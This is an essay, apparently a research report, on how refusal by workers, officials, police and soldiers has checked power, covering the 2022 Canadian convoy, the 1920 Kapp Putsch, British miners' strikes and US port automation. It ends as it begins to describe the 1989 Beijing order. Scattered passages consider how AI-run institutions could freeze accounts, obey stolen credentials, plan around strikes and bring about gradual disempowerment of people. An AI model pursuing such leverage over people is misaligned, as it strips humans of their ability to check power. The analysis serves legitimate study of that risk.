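The Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after each use. Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, led this one and released the Public Order Emergency Commission's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) on February 17, 2023. He blamed failures of policing and of cooperation between governments for letting the protest grow into an emergency, but concluded that the cabinet had met the legal threshold for using the Act. He said he did not consider the factual basis for that conclusion "overwhelming" (quoted in Canada Local News, *Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest*, 2023). Alford (2023), a critic of the declaration, pointed out that the finding did not bind the courts.

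Rouleau thought the account freezes were, overall, "appropriate and effective". He objected to some details, such as the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen, and the power to suspend a truck's insurance, which made it harder to drive the truck home legally.

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the government had not met the Act's test for declaring this kind of emergency. The Act requires that existing laws be unable to deal with the situation and that there be a threat to the security of Canada, which in this context meant serious violence for political ends, not economic damage alone. Mosley also found that the measures had breached the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable search. He still called the occupation and the border blockades "matters of serious concern" that required police action, according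 to Law360's *Ottawa files its appeal of Federal Court's ruling*.

The government appealed and lost. In *2026 FCA 6* (2026), published on January 16, the Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the government had a pressing reason to go after the money but objected to its method, which the judges called "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". Banks had to hand over customer information on a mere "reason to believe" that the customers were involved, with no warrant and no set procedure. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) reports that the ruling was unanimous.

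These rulings may not be final. The government argues that the lower courts were "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Bronskill (2026) reported on October 22 in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal* that the court would take the case. The rulings came too late to change the outcome for the people on the list. The freezes lasted days, and the first judgment against them took almost two years.

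### Controlling payments while depending on drivers and police

Freezing the accounts took very little physical work. Somebody had to note the licence plates in Ottawa, but tracing a plate to its owner and the owner to their bank accounts is clerical work. AI systems with access to the same records could do it in minutes, for far more than 57 names. An AI-run institution with the power to freeze accounts could easily threaten strikers with financial ruin. British courts did something comparable in 1984, when they seized the funds of the whole miners' union.

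Clearing the streets, however, depended on people who could refuse. For about two weeks, enough tow operators refused that the trucks stayed in place. Then the police found other operators, who removed the trucks after the police promised to cover their costs and let them hide their names. The officers also followed orders, which security forces facing a crowd do not always do. An AI-run institution in the same position would not need robots if it could find a few dozen willing tow operators and about 2,000 police officers who would obey it.

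The truckers in the convoy were a minority even in their own trade, many Canadians were sick of the protest, and the officers answered to an elected government through superiors they knew. Officers might be slower to act for an institution they believed no human controlled.

The government could also punish these particular drivers because it did not need them to drive. If most of the country's truckers had stayed at home, freezing their accounts would have left them unable to buy fuel, and the shops would have stayed empty.

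## The general strike against the Kapp Putsch in Germany, 1920

The men who seized Berlin in March 1920 had soldiers but little other support, unlike the Canadian government that faced the convoy, which had the banks, the police and most of the country's truckers on its side. They took the capital on a Saturday morning and gave up the following Wednesday, after workers, senior officials and the central bank had all refused to cooperate. Historians disagree about which refusal did most to defeat them. The answer matters here because AI could take over the work of officials and bank clerks well before it can run a railway or a gasworks.

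### An army that would not defend the government

After Germany lost the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required it to shrink its army to 100,000 men and disband the Freikorps, volunteer units that the state had paid to put down left-wing risings. One Freikorps brigade, led by the naval officer Hermann Ehrhardt, was camped about 20 kilometres from Berlin. On March 10 General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around the capital, demanded that President Friedrich Ebert keep the brigade. Ebert refused, and Lüttwitz ordered it to march on Berlin. He chose Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, to head a new government. Kapp had made no concrete preparations for governing, according to *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht* (Körner, 2023).

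On the night of March 12 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his generals to fight. Arnold Brecht, a senior Chancellery official, recalled in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966) that all but one advised against it. General Hans von Seeckt objected that the German army did not shoot at the German army. Noske had only 2,000 men against Ehrhardt's 5,000, according to Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*. He was still willing to set an ambush in a park with one company and some machine guns, but the cabinet chose to flee. Most of the ministers went to Dresden and then, because the general there would not commit himself, to Stuttgart.

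During the Kapp Putsch, army officers acted against an elected government by refusing to fire, although people tend to think of such refusals as a check on bad rulers.

### What the strikers stopped

As the ministers left, their press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike, a stoppage across many industries at once, usually with a political demand. Only the Social Democratic ministers had signed it. Brecht passed it to the newspapers, and the main union federation backed it that afternoon, according to Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021). The Communists, who loathed the government, refused at first but joined a day later. The Christian unions followed on March 15 and the civil servants' federation on March 16, after many of their members had already stopped work.

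About 12 million of the country's roughly 60 million people took part in the strike. Trains and trams stopped, nobody delivered the post or connected telephone calls, and no newspapers appeared. By Monday, March 15, the electricity, gas and water had failed in Berlin, according to German History in Documents and Images. Brecht's brother had expected this, and half an hour before the troops arrived he told Brecht by telephone that he was going to fill his bathtub.

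Kapp offered the unions a share in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp announced that strike leaders and pickets would face summary execution. Freikorps soldiers fired on marches and strikers in several towns, but the strike held. A few thousand soldiers could occupy ministries and crossroads, but they could not replace the people who ran the railways and waterworks.

Some employers supported the strikers. Feldman (1971), in *Big Business and the Kapp Putsch*, quotes a resolution in which chemical manufacturers declared solidarity with the workers "unconditionally and without reservation". Business leaders and unions later argued over who should pay for the strike days, so at least some strikers could hope to receive their wages. The strikers' demand was also simple enough for millions to act on with little organising, and Kapp could grant it by resigning.

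### Officials and the central bank

Brecht remembered how bare the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp. Before Kapp's men arrived, he collected the Chancellery's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat. A man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution and recognized only Bauer as chancellor, and he left with the stamps.

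Most of the top officials in the Berlin ministries also refused to serve Kapp, but in the eastern provinces many went over to him. Prussia later removed 88 district administrators and six more senior officials for being willing to follow the putschists. Kapp could not fill a cabinet either. Körner describes non-stop talks with conservative politicians, hardly any of whom would take a post, since failure would have ended their careers. Gustav Stresemann, who led one of the right-wing parties, would neither condemn the putsch nor work for it.

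Lüttwitz had promised the soldiers higher pay, but the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused Kapp's payment order on the narrower ground that he had no authority to issue one. Ehrhardt had enough armed men to take the money by force, but he said he was no bank robber and left it there. The refusal therefore worked partly because Ehrhardt respected it. It did not dislodge his brigade, which stayed in the government quarter until March 18.

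Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up on March 17. Politicians from two right-wing parties had made this easier by promising to press for early elections and an amnesty.

### Which refusal mattered most

For decades the standard West German account was a 1967 book by Johannes Erger, who held that officials had defeated the putsch by refusing to cooperate and by stalling, and that the strike alone would have been too weak. East German historians credited the Communist Party. In *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*, a literature review in a Marxist journal, Czitrich-Stahl and Holze object that the party was far too small to have defeated the putsch. They also suggest that a story about loyal officials suited West Germany during the street protests of the 1960s. They take a side too, crediting the unity of the labour movement in their title with saving the republic.

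Feldman thought the bureaucracy's refusal to cooperate and the general strike had together doomed Kapp, and that Erger underrated the strike's political and psychological effect. Brecht, a civil servant with good reason to favour his own profession, attributed the collapse "in equal measure" to the shallowness of the venture, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of senior officials.

The timing partly supports each side. Officials were already refusing to cooperate on Saturday morning, before anyone had stopped work, which helps explain why Kapp never had a functioning government. But he held on through the weekend and resigned only after the strike had spread across the country. The officials' refusals and the strike probably also reinforced each other. A politician deciding on Monday whether to join Kapp's cabinet could see that the ministries were ignoring Kapp and that the trams had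 stopped. Feldman's joint explanation fits this better than Erger's.

### If the offices had obeyed

If software had done the work of the officials and bank clerks, and had accepted orders from whoever held the right credentials, it would not automatically have obeyed Kapp. The Reichsbank turned him down because he lacked valid authority, and a payment system with the same rule would also have rejected him. It would have been stricter than the eastern officials who served him despite his lack of authority.

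But a usurper can steal or extort credentials. Ehrhardt's men missed the ministers by minutes, and the stamps were in Brecht's coat. If the soldiers had captured both, Brecht could still have refused to work for Kapp, whereas software that checked only the stamp would have carried out Kapp's orders. With such software, Kapp could have paid his troops, issued decrees and kept the ministries running. He would have had telephones too, because the operators who walked out did work that exchanges now do automatically. But he would still have had no trains, and no gas or running water in the capital.

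There is a good case that the strike alone would have been enough to beat Kapp. The soldiers stayed in Berlin without their pay rise, so a shortage of money was not the main problem that week. A working ministry could have ordered the trains to run, but the strikers had already stayed out after Kapp threatened to shoot them. He could not have replaced them either, because he had too few men and too many industries were at a standstill.

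But the strike hurt the strikers too, because their own taps ran dry. With money and a working administration, Kapp could have rationed supplies, hired replacements for the most urgent jobs and waited. With modern surveillance, he could also have identified the organisers. Many army commanders and conservative politicians were waiting to see who would win, and a government that paid its bills might have won their support. Even the strike call reached the newspapers through an official. The manual strike would probably still have defeated Kapp, who was badly prepared even with the credentials. The outcome against a ruler with a plan and a larger force would have depended on how long a city could go without water.

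The republic's end in 1933 shows the risk of relying on either kind of refusal. Brecht pointed out that officials could refuse Kapp without a dilemma because he was attacking the constitutional president, whereas the president himself appointed Hitler. The unions did not repeat their strike. Schneider lists mass unemployment among the reasons, along with a divided labour movement and resignation towards an opponent who seemed too strong. Gradual disempowerment would involve no putsch, and each transfer of authority to an AI system could be legal. Officials and bank staff who refuse only unauthorised orders would then have nothing to refuse, and strikers would have no obvious day to start.

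### What the strikers got

The unions continued the strike after Kapp fled, to remove the conditions that had made the putsch possible. They issued nine demands, including public ownership of key industries, the expropriation of large landowners, a purge of reactionary officials and a decisive say in forming the next government. They then began to disagree over the demands, which the Christian unions regarded as political blackmail. There was talk of a workers' government under Legien, but the two socialist parties were too far apart and Legien did not want to be chancellor. The unions settled for a promise that the government would take their demands into account while respecting the rights of parliament, and work resumed on March 23.

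Schneider reports that the government broke most of its promises. Noske lost his post, but Seeckt, who had declined to defend the government, became head of the army command. Much of Ehrhardt's brigade joined the regular army. A court convicted only one of the putschists, Kapp's interior minister Traugott von Jagow, and gave him the minimum sentence. In the June election the Social Democrats lost almost half their votes.

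In the Ruhr, the main coal and steel district, workers had taken up arms against the putsch. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze note that this resistance, together with the strike, kept the regional commander from openly joining Kapp. Tens of thousands of workers then fought on for the revolutionary demands. The army had refused to fire on Ehrhardt's brigade, but it was willing to fire on these workers when the government sent it in with the Freikorps, including units that had supported the putsch. These forces had crushed the rising by early April. Estimates of the number of workers killed, many of them after capture, range from just over 1,000 to about 1,500.

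Schneider concludes that the unions were strong enough to beat the putsch but too weak and divided to turn that strength into policy. The historian Arthur Rosenberg is harsher, writing in the journal Revolutionary History that the putsch ended in the defeat "not of the army, but of the working class". That overstates the defeat a little, since the republic survived for another 13 years and Prussia removed some disloyal officials. Still, the 12 million strikers had the power to block Kapp but very little power to direct what followed. To block him, they only had to agree that he should go. Choosing a government and deciding who should own the mines required much broader agreement, as well as soldiers who would obey that government.

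### How often general strikes succeed

Most general strikes since then have had smaller aims. *Striking Concessions from Governments* (Hamann, Johnston and Kelly, 2013) covers 75 general strikes against government reforms in Western Europe between 1980 and 2009. Governments made concessions in more than 40 per cent of cases. Coalitions and governments led by a centre or Christian Democratic party were more likely to concede.

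The chance of a concession depended heavily on what the strike was about. In an article for the politics site Good Authority, the same researchers put it at 12.3 per cent for strikes over labour law, which mainly affects union members and people in secure jobs. For state pensions it was 75.1 per cent and for social insurance 87.3 per cent. Concessions were also more common where general strikes were rare. Countries with fewer than five general strikes over those three decades saw concessions 89 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent in countries with more than five. These differences are wide, although the sample of only 75 strikes is too small for the decimals to mean much.

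These strikes put pressure on governments largely through elections. On average, a general strike was associated with a 2.2 per cent loss of the popular vote for the governing parties, and the loss was about three times as large when the strike came late in a term rather than early. The physical disruption can be modest. Spain's general strike of March 2012 cut energy use by 16 per cent, according to Social Europe, whereas Berlin in 1920 lost its power supply. An AI-run institution that never faced voters could ignore a strike like Spain's, and people would need a shutdown much closer to Berlin's to influence it.

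Research on campaigns against whole regimes is closer to the events of 1920. Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53 per cent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (McClennen, Popovic and Wright, 2022) gives a lower success rate of under 40 per cent for nonviolent mass campaigns since the early 20th century. National trade unions seem to improve the odds. *Striking it Free?* (Butcher, Gray and Mitchell, 2017) found that campaigns involving unions were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size had no reliable link to later democracy. Butcher, Gray and Mitchell attribute the unions' advantage to their local roots, their national structure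 and the state's partial dependence on their members.

*Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes, 2017) compares eight coups that popular resistance defeated with four that it did not. Zunes selected the cases, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. He concludes that resistance depends on wide mobilisation, alliances, nonviolent discipline and a refusal to recognise the new rulers, and much less on holding any particular building. Ebert's ministers had abandoned every government building in Berlin before the strike began.

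## Strikes by British miners and American dockworkers

Wolfgang Kapp had made no plans for the strike that defeated him, but the British government that faced the coal miners in 1984–85 had spent years preparing. The miners had won strikes in 1972 and 1974. They lost this one even though coal supplied a larger share of the country's electricity than it had during the earlier two, so doing essential work was clearly not enough to win. American dockworkers won a large pay rise with a three-day strike in 2024, and then had to bargain over the machines that could replace them.

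| | 1972 | 1974 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal's share of electricity | About three quarters | Roughly two thirds | Over 80% |
| Coal stocks | Some power stations down to a few days' supply | Low enough for ministers to ration electricity to industry | 23 million tonnes at power stations, about six months' supply |
| Length | Seven weeks | Four weeks, after a three-month overtime ban | 51 weeks |
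| Outcome | Large pay rise | The government fell and its successor settled | Return to work with no settlement |

### The strikes of 1972 and 1974

The miners began the 1972 dispute with an overtime ban, which *Governing in Hard Times* (Hughes, 2012) dates to November 1, 1971. The pits had therefore been producing less coal for about ten weeks when the strike closed all 289 of them in January. Coal generated three quarters of Britain's electricity, according to a BBC report reprinted in the Macau Daily Times.

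Power stations could have kept running for a while on coal that had already been mined, so the strikers sent flying pickets, groups who travelled to depots and power stations to turn deliveries away. According to Taylor's *National coal strike 1972*, once coal had stopped moving, they targeted the oil that power stations use to light their boilers. *The 1972 Miners' Strike* (Phillips, 2006) describes how around 2,000 miners and supporters tried to keep staff out of Longannet power station in Scotland, where 400 police officers held them back.

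Other workers helped the miners. According to Counterfire, a socialist website, power workers at Hackney in London shut down their own station because three oil tankers had got in. Barking, another London station, had eight days' coal left on February 5. By the end of the strike, 12 stations had closed and 1.4 million people were out of work. In Birmingham, a mass picket closed the Saltley fuel depot, according to the University of Kent's *History of Mining Strikes*. An official inquiry recommended a large pay rise, and the miners returned to work after seven weeks.

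The miners started another overtime ban on November 12, 1973, just after war in the Middle East had made oil, the obvious substitute for coal, scarce and expensive. Edward Heath's Conservative government responded by limiting most of industry to three days of electricity a week. The miners began a full strike on February 10, 1974. Heath had already called an election for the end of the month. He lost, and the new Labour government got the miners to return by raising their pay.

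The power stations still had coal when the government lost the election. The three-day week had made stocks last longer than ministers had feared, and the government could probably have held out for some weeks more. It lost because it had asked voters to back it and too few did. Much of the pressure came through an election, as in most general strikes in Western Europe since 1980.

### What the government changed

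The 1972 strike had overwhelmed the committees that were supposed to manage emergencies. Hughes describes a secret review afterwards, which led to a new Civil Contingencies Unit in the Cabinet Office. In 1977, while the Conservatives were in opposition, the Conservative politician Nicholas Ridley and some colleagues wrote a confidential annex to a policy report on how a future government could beat a strike in a vulnerable industry such as coal. Saville (1985) reproduces a summary from The Economist. The annex recommended building up coal stocks, above all at power stations, planning for imports and recruiting non-union lorry drivers. It also recommended equipping power stations to burn oil as well as coal, cutting off strikers' money and setting up a mobile police squad.

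Margaret Thatcher's government was not ready for a miners' strike when it took office. In February 1981 it withdrew a plan to close pits because it thought it would lose one. Howell, the energy secretary, wrote her a nine-page minute, *Power Station Fuel Stocks and Endurance*, and officials began planning in secret for a long stoppage.

Building the stockpile was simple but expensive. Pits were producing more coal than they could sell. Each summer from 1981 to 1983, the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations in England and Wales, moved the surplus to its own sites and paid for the coal only when it was burned. The government covered the extra cost. Coal in a power station's yard is much harder to picket than coal at the pithead, because nobody has to drive it past the strikers. The Board also stored the oil, gases and chemicals its stations needed to keep running.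 Its staff remembered the pickets of 1972 and, according to Ledger and Sallis's inside account, had seen no sign that the miners' leader, Arthur Scargill, had changed his approach.

Oil made a bigger difference than the 1977 annex might imply, because the Board already had oil-fired stations that had been too costly to run since the 1970s price rises. It used them heavily during the strike, and oil produced 44 per cent of public electricity between April and December 1984, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1985), the record of parliamentary debates. Imported coal hardly mattered to the power stations. The energy secretary, Peter Walker, told Parliament in November that the Board was receiving "virtually no supplies from imports" (Hansard (1984)).

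Rail workers refused to run many coal trains, so private haulage firms, often with non-union drivers, carried coal by road. Police forces coordinated their response nationally, moved officers between counties and stopped carloads of miners long before they reached a picket line. At the Orgreave coking plant in June 1984, thousands of police, some on horseback, defeated a mass picket of the kind that had closed Saltley. Police made more than 11,000 arrests over the course of the strike.

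### The seizure of the union's money

In the summer of 1984, the South Wales branch of the National Union of Mineworkers lost control of its funds after two haulage companies sued it over picketing. In September, two Yorkshire miners who objected to the strike persuaded a High Court judge that it broke the national union's rules because there had been no national ballot. The union's leaders kept calling the strike official, and the judge fined the union £200,000 for contempt of court. It refused to pay, and on October 25 the court ordered the seizure of all its assets. The union had already moved millions of pounds to Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland, and accountants acting for the court spent months tracing the money. At the end of November, the court also put a receiver in charge of the union's finances.

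Unlike the Canadian freeze, this required a court order and took money from an organisation rather than from individual truck owners. But it also failed to end the dispute by itself, and the strike lasted another four months.

Individual miners had been short of money from the start. The union could not afford regular strike pay, but under the welfare rules officials treated strikers as if they received some, and deducted about £15 a week from their families' benefits. Women in the mining towns ran communal kitchens, and unions at home and abroad sent food and cash. The seizure of the union's funds made it harder to pay for pickets' travel and other organising, but most of the help for households did not pass through the national union's accounts.

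### A divided union

The union's rules required 55 per cent of members to vote for a national strike. David Metz, then a civil servant in the Department of Energy, argues in History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* that the union's leaders avoided a ballot because they doubted they would win it. Local ballots suggest their doubts were justified. In the large Nottinghamshire coalfield, 73 per cent voted against striking.

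At the end of March 1984, about 60 of Britain's 170 pits were still working to some degree, most of them in Nottinghamshire and the Midlands. Their weekly deliveries to power stations rose from 300,000 tonnes in early April to 650,000 by September. Many of the men who kept working were at newer pits that the closures did not threaten, and many resented being told to strike without a vote.

The government also took care to keep other groups from joining the strike. Running the power stations at full capacity depended on staff whose unions could have stopped them, and Cabinet papers show that ministers and managers were nervous about this. The Board's chairman, Walter Marshall, described getting his staff to take on unusual tasks as an "extremely delicate operation" (quoted by Jones, in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike*). Leaders of the power unions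 had told him privately that a victory for Scargill would undermine their moderate leadership.

The government came closest to losing in October, when the pit deputies, who were responsible for safety underground, threatened to strike. Their union had about 17,000 members, who voted for a strike by more than four to one. No pit could legally operate without deputies, so a strike would have closed the Nottinghamshire pits too. The deputies called it off after the Coal Board, the state company that ran the mines, offered them a new review procedure for closures. The government could concede something to them because they wanted much less than the miners did.

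Miners began returning in larger numbers in November. On December 29 Walker guaranteed that there would be no power cuts in 1985. Jones argues in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat* that ministers timed the announcement for maximum propaganda effect, just as they expected another 15,000 men to give up the strike. By February more than half of the union's members were at work. On March 3, 1985, delegates voted to end the strike.

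### The arithmetic of endurance

How long a stockpile lasts depends on how fast it shrinks:

Weeks of supply = stocks ÷ (weekly use − weekly deliveries)

Metz reports that power stations held 23 million tonnes of coal in March 1984, and that this would have lasted about six months with no deliveries at all, as long as the Board made full use of oil and nuclear power. That implies coal use of roughly 880,000 tonnes a week. Applying the deliveries he reports to the same starting stock gives:

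| Weekly deliveries | Weeks of supply |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 300,000 tonnes (early April) | 39 |
| 450,000 tonnes (end of May) | 53 |
| 650,000 tonnes (September) | 98 |

The first 300,000 tonnes of coal delivered each week made the stockpile last 13 weeks longer. The last 200,000 tonnes added another 45 weeks because they brought deliveries close to consumption, and a stockpile never runs out if the two are equal. This is why the working pits mattered so much even though most of the industry was on strike.

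These figures are rough, because people use more electricity in winter and the government would have had to start rationing well before the coal ran out. Metz thought the government's position would have been comfortable for only about three months if the strike had been solid. But the real stockpile lasted at least as well as the formula predicts. It stood at 15.5 million tonnes at the end of August, according to Hansard (1984), a fall of about 300,000 tonnes a week since March.

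The same equation applies to the strikers, with savings in place of coal and gifts and benefits in place of deliveries. Most of them held out for far longer than 26 weeks. Metz concludes that a united strike starting in the autumn would almost certainly have won, and that Thatcher was lucky. Others attribute the defeat to the failure to stop coal moving by road and to less support from other unions than in 1972. The two explanations are compatible, since both concern how much fuel reached the power stations.

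If the power stations had not burned extra oil, they would have used coal much faster, and the same stocks and deliveries might not have lasted through the winter. The stockpile, the oil and the Nottinghamshire miners each made up for what the others could not supply, and it is hard to say which the government could have done without.

### Coal, oil and chokepoints

The best-known account of why coal strikes could be so powerful is *Carbon democracy*, an article by the political theorist Timothy Mitchell that he expanded into a book in 2011. It connects the rise and decline of mass democracy to the way fuel moves. Industrial economies in the late 19th century ran on coal, which is heavy and took huge numbers of people to dig and carry. It travelled from mine to factory along a few railway lines and canals. Miners worked out of their managers' sight, which made it easier to organise. Miners,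 railwaymen and dockers could halt everything that depended on coal by stopping it at a chokepoint.

Mitchell thinks earlier workers had grievances and ideas but lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen" (quoted on the web page *Democracy and fossil fuels*). He sees the vote, social insurance and the welfare state as largely concessions to people who could cut off the energy supply.

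Oil weakened this power. It comes up under its own pressure or with pumps, and a small workforce produces it above ground, under supervision. Pipelines replace railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if one port closes. Because oil can take many alternative routes, there are fewer points where a stoppage can block the whole flow. Mitchell argues that American planners understood this after the Second World War and encouraged Western Europe's switch to oil partly to weaken the coal unions.

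One objection is that the switch from coal to oil can be explained without a motive to weaken the miners. A reader commenting on Progressive Economics Forum's *Technology and Democracy (continued)* (2019) pointed out that cars cannot run on coal, and that power stations went on burning it. This is a fair point about why countries adopted oil, but oil could have weakened the miners whatever the reason.

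A more serious objection is that oil has chokepoints too. In late 1978 striking oil workers in Iran cut off most of the country's production, which helped bring down the Shah within months. In September 2000 a few thousand British farmers and hauliers blocked refineries and fuel depots, and most petrol stations ran dry in about a week. Coal also did not bring democracy to the Soviet Union, which had some of the world's largest coalfields, while New Zealand and Denmark became democracies with little help from miners. Workers' ability to use a chokepoint seems to depend at least as much on whether they can organise and whether the state will shoot them as on what passes through it.

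The strike of 1984–85 supports part of Mitchell's argument, since tankers brought the oil that replaced so much coal. But the strikers would still have had a good chance of winning if the Nottinghamshire miners had joined them. The physical layout of the energy system gave the miners less leverage than in 1972, and they lost much of what remained because they were divided.

### Three days at the American ports

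On October 1, 2024, dockworkers went on strike at 36 ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts, according to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted*. It was the first coastwide strike by their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), since 1977. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports 45,000 strikers, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports 20,000. The disputed contract covered about 25,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike*, so the larger figure probably includes members who do other work.

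The strike lasted three days. The employers, who bargain together as the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed to raise pay by 62 per cent over six years, taking the top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour. They had already offered nearly 50 per cent, so the strike added perhaps 12 points.

The dockworkers' three-day strike was too short to empty many shelves. Importers had brought goods in early, and economists expected real damage only if a strike lasted much more than a week, as ABC News' *Longshoremen reach tentative agreement with ports, shippers, averting a potential strike* reported when a second strike threatened. The employers gave way to avoid a long strike, and they could afford to after several very profitable years for shipping. President Joe Biden, with an election five weeks away, declined to use his legal power to order the strikers back to work.

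The deal on pay left automation to be negotiated by January 15, 2025. The union wanted to ban even semi-automated yard cranes like those already in use in Virginia and in Bayonne, New Jersey. According to the Journal of Commerce (2024), employers would resist this because almost nobody was building new container terminals in the United States, so handling more cargo meant stacking containers more densely, which required automated cranes. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side in December, and the two sides settled a week before the deadline. Union members ratified the contract by nearly 99 per cent, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025).

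### What the contract allows

USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 30, 2030, restricts automation in several ways:

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container equipment. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that lift containers on and off ships.
- They may add semi-automated yard cranes, which workers can operate remotely. But there must be at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.
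- They must notify the union before they buy other significant new technology and must negotiate over staffing. If talks fail for about six months, the dispute goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding.
- A terminal that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work there if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation.

The union can therefore block full automation for six years, but it can only delay most other technology and bargain over its terms. The definition of "fully automated" is also narrow, so a terminal where machines do nearly everything would not count if a person still did some of the work. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice-president, claimed in an essay quoted by Recycling Today that yard cranes already did 95 per cent of their work automatically. Requiring one operator per crane protects jobs because Bayonne's system would otherwise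 let one person handle several cranes by video.

The contract also covers the desk work of clerks, who plan the order in which containers go on and off a ship. This work stays within the union's jurisdiction even when it is done on a computer. So workers who can stop the cranes have used that power to protect colleagues whose work software could more easily take over. They have also secured a share of the gains from machinery. Since 1960 shipping companies have paid a "container royalty" on cargo to compensate for the jobs that containers eliminated, and the new contract restored payments on the full tonnage.

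The dockworkers traded some of their blocking power for money and a temporary limit on their replacement by machines. The limit is worth more than its cost to employers suggests, because it preserves the union's leverage for the next negotiation, in 2030.

### Port automation since the strike

The employers regard the contract as permission to modernise. In its 2024 annual report, USMX called it a framework for introducing new technology. Labor Notes reported in January 2025 that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had, and that the extra jobs in New Jersey would involve maintaining the cranes rather than operating them.

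On the West Coast a different union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), has long accepted automation in return for other benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) notes that the ILWU's contract forbids it to interfere with "labor-saving devices" and lets employers introduce robotic technology. At one terminal in Long Beach, automated trucks and cranes have replaced human operators across much of the yard. Elsewhere, including in Australia, the dispute has widened from cranes to software, as The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports.

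Some physical jobs have been hard to automate. Workers still climb around on ships to fasten containers with metal rods. Bylett (2026) reported in November, in *Widespread container securing system innovation*, that companies were still developing machines to do this.

That same month, a dispute in Los Angeles and Long Beach showed that a small group of workers can still threaten a partly automated port. About 250 security guards from a local branch of the ILWU prepared to strike after more than a year of negotiations. They control the terminal gates and inspect incoming trucks and workers. They make up about 2 per cent of the ILWU workforce there but guard terminals that handle around 85 per cent of the cargo at Long Beach and 33 per cent at Los Angeles (Schuler, 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*). The larger fear was that thousands of dockworkers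 would refuse to cross their picket lines.

The ports had just handled record volumes, including equipment for building AI data centres (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026). On November 21 the employers announced a tentative agreement, which the guards still had to ratify (Reuters, *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal*, 2026).

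A guard is not obviously hard to replace, since cameras and automatic gates could do much of the job and an employer could hire other guards. This group was dangerous to employers because it had the solidarity of workers they could not replace quickly. Automation that replaced the crane drivers and clerks would also remove most of the people who might honour a guard's picket line.

### Planning and physical work

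Desk work did much to defeat the miners in 1984. Officials calculated how much coal to store and what it would cost. The Electricity Board adapted its computer models for planning the power system to forecast fuel supplies months ahead and update the forecasts as the strike went on. Ministers decided which groups to settle with separately and when to tell the public that there would be no power cuts. Planning continued after the strike. Coal stocks were back to 18.6 million tonnes by July 1985 (Hansard (1985)), and the Cabinet Office's *Power Station Endurance* briefed Thatcher on the coal needed to withstand a strike in the winter of 1986–87.

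AI systems could do most of this planning, and for every important industry at once. They could estimate how long each port, warehouse and power station would last without a given group of workers, and recommend extra stocks or alternative routes where that time was too short. They might also identify a small group like the pit deputies or the port guards early, and suggest offering it a generous contract before anyone considered striking. Human workers would then lose leverage even if robots took none of their jobs.

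But people have to carry out such plans. Miners dug the coal in the stockpile, train crews moved it, and power workers kept the oil-fired stations running. A ship that avoids a striking port needs dockworkers at another one. Any of these workers could refuse, and in 1972 enough of them did. Planning lets an institution outlast a strike by one group of workers as long as the others keep working. They may well do so if they are paid on time and have no dispute of their own. British miners built up the stockpile in the early 1980s for ordinary wages, even though its purpose was no secret.

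Stockpiling also works only for things that can be stored. Coal keeps for years, but policing and hospital care cannot be stored at all, and a power grid can store only a small part of the electricity it needs. The coal stockpiles of 1984 would not have helped if the power-station staff had gone on strike too.

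## Soldiers ordered against crowds in Beijing and Leipzig, 1989

A government facing a crowd needs soldiers or police who will act against it that day. In 1989, two communist governments sent armed forces against peaceful crowds less than five months apart. In Beijing, a general refused to lead his troops into the city, his superiors replaced him, and the army opened fire. In Leipzig, about 8,000 police, militiamen and soldiers stood ready to break up a march on October 9 and then let it pass, though hardly any of them openly disobeyed an order.

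### General Xu's refusal

Students had been protesting in Beijing since April, and on May 17 Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided to impose martial law. The next afternoon the regional military headquarters summoned Major General Xu Qinxian from hospital. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from Beijing. His superiors ordered him to send 15,000 men into the city by May 20, with weapons, ammunition and at least 200 armoured vehicles.

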